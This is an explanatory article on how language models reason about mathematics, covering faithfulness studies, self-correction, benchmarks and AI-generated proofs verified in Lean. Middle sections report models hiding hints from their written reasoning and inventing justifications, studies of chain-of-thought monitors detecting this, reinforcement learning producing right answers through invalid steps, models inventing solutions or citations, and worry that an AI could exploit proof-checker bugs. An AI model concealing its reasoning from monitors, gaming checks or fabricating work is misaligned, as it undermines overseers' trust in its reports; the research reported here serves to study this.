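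| Model | Wrong arithmetic | Changed units | False claim by the problem's author | Missing steps | Irrelevant extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

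Arithmetic errors reduced accuracy the most, but they affected larger models much less. On the researchers' fitted line, a model ten times as large keeps about 19 percentage points more of its original accuracy after such an error. This figure is approximate because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models. The results for changed units are harder to interpret because many questions don't say which unit the answer should be in.

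In one question, Mark has 42 + 14 = 56 buttons and gives away half. When the partial solution it was given put the sum at 54, GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given 40 − 7 = 89 in another question, Gemini 3 Flash identified the error as a "typo" and continued with 33. Mistral Large reached the right answer to that question by redoing the calculation, without identifying the wrong number.

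A large drop in accuracy shows that the model used the faulty step. If accuracy does not drop, the model may have noticed the error, or it may not have needed that step to solve the problem. These solutions took only 3 to 10 steps, and a strong model can start over after a bad beginning.

Researchers can also test whether the written steps matter by removing some of them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. Between 30% and 60% of the models' steps had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. An answer can therefore depend on some steps but hardly at all on many others.

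### Training on the wrong steps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the steps need to make sense. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm explored it, and a correct path. For some models, the researchers swapped the search records between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the problem.

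On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on correct steps found a path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on swapped steps and 10.0% for a model trained without steps. On a looser type of maze that contained loops, models trained on correct and swapped steps scored 56.2% and 89.1%, respectively. The swapped steps can't have contained information about the maze being solved, but they may have helped in the way filler tokens do.

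Reinforcement learning did not make the steps more reliable. On the mazes with loops, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct steps from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so keeping the search valid earned no extra reward.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the group, shows where the content of the steps does matter. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial school problems that took up to 15 operations, and a program can check every step. Always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

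| Steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model did slightly better with no steps (last row) than with swapped steps (81.7%). Its successes with swapped steps came mostly from short problems, which it could evidently solve in its hidden states. On long problems, correct steps made a large difference and swapped steps were useless. Light scrambling did no harm, perhaps because the names and values were still in the text, where the model could attend to them.

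Even the model trained only on correct steps sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid solution. Its solutions were invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations didn't follow the required format, and most of the rest used a wrong quantity in some step. A step fails the check if it uses the wrong quantity, even when that quantity happens to have the right value.

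These small models show that a network can benefit from steps that make no sense, and that rewarding right answers can fail to produce valid steps. But they can't show how often this happens in large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text in which later steps usually follow from earlier ones. *Position* (2025), also from Kambhampati's group, reports that pretrained Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect steps than after training on correct ones. Those models may already have known much of what they needed, however. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending their results directly to the leading models.

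### Whether the steps describe the computation

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was unfaithful, although the model gave it after answering rather than as a chain of thought. In 2025 Anthropic tested the faithfulness of reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

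Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space. Training Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems made it more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often invented a justification for the wrong answer.

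A model could easily use these hints without writing anything, because a single forward pass is enough to process "the answer is A" and change the answer. If using a hint requires a longer calculation than one pass can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results, and the hint's influence then shows in the text.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this idea by giving models clues to questions they had failed in all ten earlier attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues required calculation, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't work out without writing, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

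That standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model that writes 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 7 = 23 would pass even if it gave a false account of where the calculation came from. When METR required models to mention the clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clue was complex. Still, another model that read only the question, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. The unusual prompt METR used to make the models rely on the clues may also have made them mention the clues more often.

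Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models from six families hints that pointed to wrong answers and found a similar pattern. When a hint stated the answer outright, every model sometimes followed it without mentioning it. Compared with how often each model chose the same answer without a hint, this happened 3 percentage points more often for gpt-oss-120b and 38 points more often for GPT-5.5. When the hint required calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. The difference between the two kinds of hint may be partly because models can't work out the harder hints or are less willing to follow them.

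Models differ in which hints they can decode without written steps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could decode hints such as "(381 × 350) mod 4" this way, while most of the other models couldn't. As models compute more in a single pass, they might follow more hints without showing it in their written reasoning, but so far they usually write out the calculation even when they don't need to.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since it has to compress a computation spread across the whole network. Models mentioned hints more often when given more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

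*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints, though less often in reasoning models than in standard ones. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time. Still, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, correcting about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models.

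Developers publish too little to settle how faithful their models' written reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### Noticing a wrong step

Early attempts at self-correction often made models' answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review a finished answer and then answer the question again. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Changing the review instructions didn't solve the problem.

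Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the known answers to decide when to stop. This raised GPT-4's score to 97.5%, since the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without the known answers, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The models' main weakness was therefore judging whether an answer was right. Voting worked better than debate for the same number of responses. The most common of nine GPT-3.5 answers was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% when three copies of the model debated and produced nine responses.

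Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards addresses this weakness indirectly. The reward depends on the final answer, so training can teach a model to correct its mistakes and keep answers that are already right.

Models seem to have some ability to correct their own reasoning before this training. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected them, even without having been trained to write long chains of thought. This is compatible with the results of Huang and colleagues, who asked models to review their own finished answers, because an inserted error such as 40 − 7 = 89 is easier to notice than a mistake the model was likely to make itself.

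Reasoning models also express doubt about steps that don't look wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from those that follow only an expression of doubt. Standard models rarely made corrections prompted by doubt alone, while Qwen-based reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters made them consistently. The study counted only corrections that led to a right answer, so it doesn't show how often doubt led to a wrong one.

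Small standard models correct themselves poorly. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models and concluded that they fail mainly because they don't notice their errors. But even when the researchers showed them where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so noticing is only part of the difficulty. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models locate errors better when they write their reasoning as separate steps and can restart from the last correct one. It also found that existing self-correction systems can break more answers than they fix.

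A stronger model doesn't necessarily correct a larger share of its own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which is plausible because a strong model gets the easy problems right and its remaining mistakes are on hard ones.

### The dispute over the word "reasoning"

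Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in Quanta Magazine that the company's models reason as people do. In May 2026 one of them solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. The best argument for Bubeck's view is that nobody had written this proof before, so the model can't have copied it. A long proof is valid only if its steps fit together, and that fit would be hard to explain if later steps didn't depend on earlier ones. Bubeck also says that the failures in the Apple study came from a quirk of training that doesn't affect models from GPT-5.5 onward.

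Kambhampati accepts that the models produce such results but doubts this explanation. He hypothesizes that they perform "approximate retrieval", piecing together a plausible solution from the worked examples in their training. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps work like words a person mumbles to jog their memory, and needn't describe anything. Its strongest point is that a model trained on human reasoning would write text that looks like reasoning whether or not it was reasoning. Training usually rewards the final answer, and small models can reach right answers after invalid steps. The view also fits the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks provide plenty of rewards.

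Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains that if a model is right for the wrong reasons, its past successes are a poor guide to whether it can be trusted on a new kind of problem, especially one where nobody can check the answer.

Researchers could test the two views by taking problems that a model can't solve without written steps and that resemble nothing in its training, then changing one intermediate result. If later steps follow from earlier ones, the answer should change to exactly what the altered number implies, or the model should correct the change. If the steps only help the model recall an answer, the answer should often stay the same with no correction. When Zhu and colleagues altered a carry, the result matched the reasoning view's prediction, except in multiplications by 1, where the model tended to ignore the change. Both kinds of behaviour can therefore occur in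 one model, but multiplication is too familiar a task to show which view is right.

Researchers can run the same test inside the network. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer to calculate in "latent" thoughts instead of text. On two-step problems, they could read the intermediate result in its hidden states, and swapping in the result from another problem changed the answer. With four or more steps, they could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results, which suggests that the network had learned shortcuts.

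Outside researchers can't yet do either test properly on the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

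## From school word problems to research mathematics

Outsiders can check the leading models' answers and proofs even without the raw chains of thought. Mathematics tests have had to become much harder as the models improved. Each test in this table separated strong models from weak ones until the best models got nearly everything right.

| Test | Problems | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
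| GSM8K | School word problems that take two to eight steps | 20.6% (2021) | 95.5% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| MATH | 12,500 problems from high-school competitions | about 7% (2021) | 94.8% (o1, 2024) |
| AIME | A yearly competition for strong high-school students | 9.3% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 99.5% (o4-mini with Python, 2025) |
| FrontierMath | New problems up to research level | under 2% (2024) | 94% (September 2026) |

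By September 2024, GSM8K and MATH no longer distinguished the best models. AIME still did, but only until April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) quotes the announcement, which reports AIME 2025 scores of 98.4% for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini. Both models could run Python programs, and OpenAI acknowledged that this makes the exam considerably easier.

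The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred problems written by mathematicians, in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private to limit contamination. A program checks each answer, and the mathematicians tried to make the answers hard to guess. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of that year.

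### What a right answer leaves open

All four tests grade the final answer, and a model can reach a right answer without a valid argument. Suppose the task is to find the largest possible number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on it. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A model that extends the doubling pattern will get the answer for five points right without deriving it, but will answer 32 for six points, where the maximum is 31.

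A proof must give a reason that covers every case, so a grader can see whether the reason is missing. Models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning often enough to affect evaluations. When Wen and colleagues required valid reasoning as well as correct answers on AIME problems, the base model no longer seemed able to catch up with the trained one.

In June 2025, Davis tested three versions of ChatGPT on 20 problems that he thought a talented mathematics student could solve. The best version, o4-mini with web search, scored about 83%. One problem asked for a proof with an obvious part and a second part that was easy to overlook. All three versions got the obvious part right, but none proved the second part at first. The o3 model stated the second part correctly but proved it only after Davis asked. The o4-mini version without web search attempted a proof that contained several obviously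 false statements.

Two of the versions missed cases even on questions with a definite answer. Davis asked for all numbers x such that rounding x up to a whole number and multiplying the result by x gives a product between 32 and 50. Both found the positive solutions but missed negative ones such as −6.5, which rounds up to −6 and gives a product of 39.

An unsolved problem has no known answer to compare with, so a proof is usually the only good evidence that a model has solved it.

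### Proofs at the olympiads

Contestants in the USA Mathematical Olympiad write proofs for six problems, each graded out of seven points. In *Proof or Bluff* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' solutions to that year's problems soon after the contest, before the problems could enter training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model they tested scored below 5%. Some of these models did very well on AIME.

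The solutions contained logical errors and unsupported assumptions, and treated crucial steps as trivial. The models also generalized from patterns in small cases without proof, which often earns full marks on a test that grades only the answer.

Four months later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each company's model solved the first five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its solutions. A gold medal is hard enough to win that even very successful mathematicians may list it on their CVs all their lives, according to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of AI quoted in Quanta Magazine.

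The rise from 25% to 83% overstates how fast any one kind of model improved, because the contests differed and the companies used unreleased experimental models. Still, it shows that the failures in March did not reflect a lasting inability to write proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind had reached only silver level. Its systems needed people to translate the problems into formal language, and they took up to three days on some problems.

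### Research problems with expert graders

Olympiad problems have short solutions that use standard school techniques. First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, asks for proofs of statements that come up in research. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the second batch of ten problems, which the organisers graded in June 2026. They wanted to test publicly available models because the companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models in a pilot round in February. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the rules.

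Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, much as a journal accepts a paper subject to small revisions. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven, using the same model but calling other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline.

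The difference between those scores shows how much the system around a model can affect its results. According to Howlett, a basic language model tends to respond to an unsolved problem with a statement that it is too hard, or with an invented solution or citation. Developers therefore use other models to check its work, generate feedback and prompt it to continue. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro combines several models in this way.

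The systems were good at finding obscure results in the literature and at trying known techniques repeatedly. In one case, a model carried out a strategy that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious. The systems also produced a lot of worthless text, and people had to search through it for anything useful.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested research calculations in theoretical physics that have definite answers. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems correctly, for less than $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. When models score this high, errors in a test's own answers can affect the result as much as errors by the model.

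By then, models had begun to solve previously unsolved problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI first solved the unit distance problem, described in the previous section, in May 2026. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released about 700 results at once. Graders can't spend two days on every ten of these, so mathematicians increasingly rely on computers to check the proofs.

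### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. AI can now do much of the translation into Lean, so Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check a paper.

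Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can build and pass around. A proof of "If A, then C" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of C. The earlier example of deduction had a known fact, A, and the rules "If A, then C", "If C, then E" and "If E, then F". Call the proof of A a, and the functions for the three rules f, g and h. The proof of F is then

$$h(g(f(a)))$$

Here f(a) proves C, g turns this into a proof of E, and h turns that into a proof of F. If a model leaves out the middle step and writes h(f(a)), Lean rejects the proof, because h needs a proof of E and f(a) proves C. Lean checks even an enormous proof by making many simple comparisons like this one. The part of Lean that makes them, the kernel, is small compared with the rest of the system.

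People don't normally write out every function by hand. They give Lean commands that build the proof, and they can leave gaps while they work. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) shows that the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof of any statement, even 2 = 2. Someone could also add a false assumption, such as 2 = 3, and derive other results from it. Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on, so a reader can detect both the use of "sorry" and any added assumptions.

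Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proof writers don't have to start from those foundations each time, because they can cite results from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

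Before AI could help, formalising a difficult proof took years. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years to formalise and filled about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. The far greater length makes the work harder to check. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena blog, to look at the code, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile it only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

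### Bugs in the checker

If Lean's kernel works correctly, a proof that Lean accepts has no invalid step. But the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that researchers found several bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026, partly because AI had become good at finding them. Some mathematicians worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI try this unless someone had asked it to.

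The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to check the same proof with several programs written by different people, which are unlikely to share the bug. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

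No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the problem with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. For all natural numbers a, b, c and n,

$$n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

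A mistake like this does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failed attempts will eventually expose it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author added the condition that a is less than 0, the statement would be trivially true, because no natural number satisfies that condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted "Fermat's Last Theorem" would be badly misled.

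An expert can read a one-line formal statement in a moment, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. For example, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills many thousands of pages. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

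He argues in the Xena post that the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them. That is reasonable, because most random errors in the definitions would make so precise a classification false. But a proof is weaker evidence than a careful reading, since an error could also make the theorem easier to prove.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

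$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line in the complex plane. The positions of the zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

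An unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026. Anthropic reported that the attempt still improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of the work. Alpöge had Claude combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, then guided it to the corresponding setting for the full problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied dozens of surprising ideas. One was to repeat a construction called a theta lift about √X times when adding up information about the primes up to X.

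According to Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published a related advance on October 6, and by November 16 he and Claude had a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. This final stretch took about six weeks, though he had been working with Claude for months. His account is the main evidence of who contributed what, and it suggests that a skilled mathematician chose the direction and the model did much of the hardest work.

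Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, a proof of that length would be entirely correct about once in 24 million attempts, by the p^t formula from the discussion of compounding errors. A proof checker makes such long proofs possible because it rejects each faulty step, and the model can try again until no faulty steps remain.

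The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release. They followed the four questions from the Xena post:

| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file |
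| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

Mathlib's statement is short enough for a reader to check. For every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s \ne -2(n+1)\ \text{for every natural number } n,\quad s \ne 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

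The natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but has one in Lean, which requires every function to have a value everywhere.

Sutherland (2026) documents the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code consists of 175,187 files, and the main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so its proof contains no "sorry" placeholders or hidden assumptions. An independently written checker called nanoda took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that can't run as a program, which protected them from any harmful code in the original files.

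These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain the proof. Williams notes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere in mathematics. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it greatly. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, also has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, which he says is far from ready.

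### Quantum computers and random inputs

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture came from a question about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Most known dramatic speedups rely on a hidden pattern in the input, such as a repeating sequence. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could also have an exponential advantage on random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern.

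They reduced the question to one about polynomials. Suppose a quantum computer looks at a string of bits T times and then answers yes or no. Its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T, whose value is always between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits and degree 2:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

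The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 if x₂ is 1 and not at all if x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, and that of x₃ is 0.01.

According to the conjecture, if the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, some bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the result hardly varies. In the example, reading x₄ = 1 narrows f to between 0.6 and 0.9. If the conjecture holds, the number of bits the ordinary computer has to read grows only as a fixed power of T.

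The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture with its own research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean verified it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. The final version shows that, for a fixed variance of its values, a polynomial of degree d has a bit with influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

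In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he had not yet understood the proof, but he believes it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts have read and understood it. Four of them, from MIT and Stanford, have written an exposition. People therefore understood this proof within weeks, whereas they have barely begun to understand the Riemann proof. Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's system added to what the model could have done alone.

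### The cheapest way to connect a network

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. If the link from A to B has weight 1, B to C has weight 2 and A to C has weight 3, the tree uses the first two links and has a total weight of 3. Computer scientists had long wanted an algorithm that finds the tree in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

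They already had one that makes random choices. The best algorithm without randomness was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network anyone could store. Closing this gap matters little in practice, but it had been a major open problem for decades.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on November 23, 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with minimal intellectual help from people. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three carefully verified its argument, then simplified and clarified it. Checking it themselves, instead of with Lean as for the Riemann hypothesis, was practical because they could follow the argument. Their statement doesn't include how long the model took.

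### The errors mathematicians still report

OpenAI's release in October provides the largest sample of AI mathematics so far. The Xena post counts 722 papers. Their authors have since retracted three because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Mathematicians have not yet read all the papers carefully, so three is only a minimum for the number with serious mistakes.

Lean code doesn't guarantee a paper's main result if it covers only part of the paper. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Buzzard suspects that it published the papers before finishing some of the formalisations.

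Some objections to AI proofs are mistaken. Aaronson complains that critics declare a proof false because its Lean files contain unused code or differ slightly from the version in ordinary language. Unused code can't invalidate a theorem that the checker has accepted, and a difference in wording affects the formal result only if it changes the theorem's statement or a definition it relies on.

People also misread correct theorems. After PSI announced its result, one computer scientist told his many followers that it had ended hopes of quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones. The theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured that this kind didn't exist. It doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers by finding a repeating pattern.
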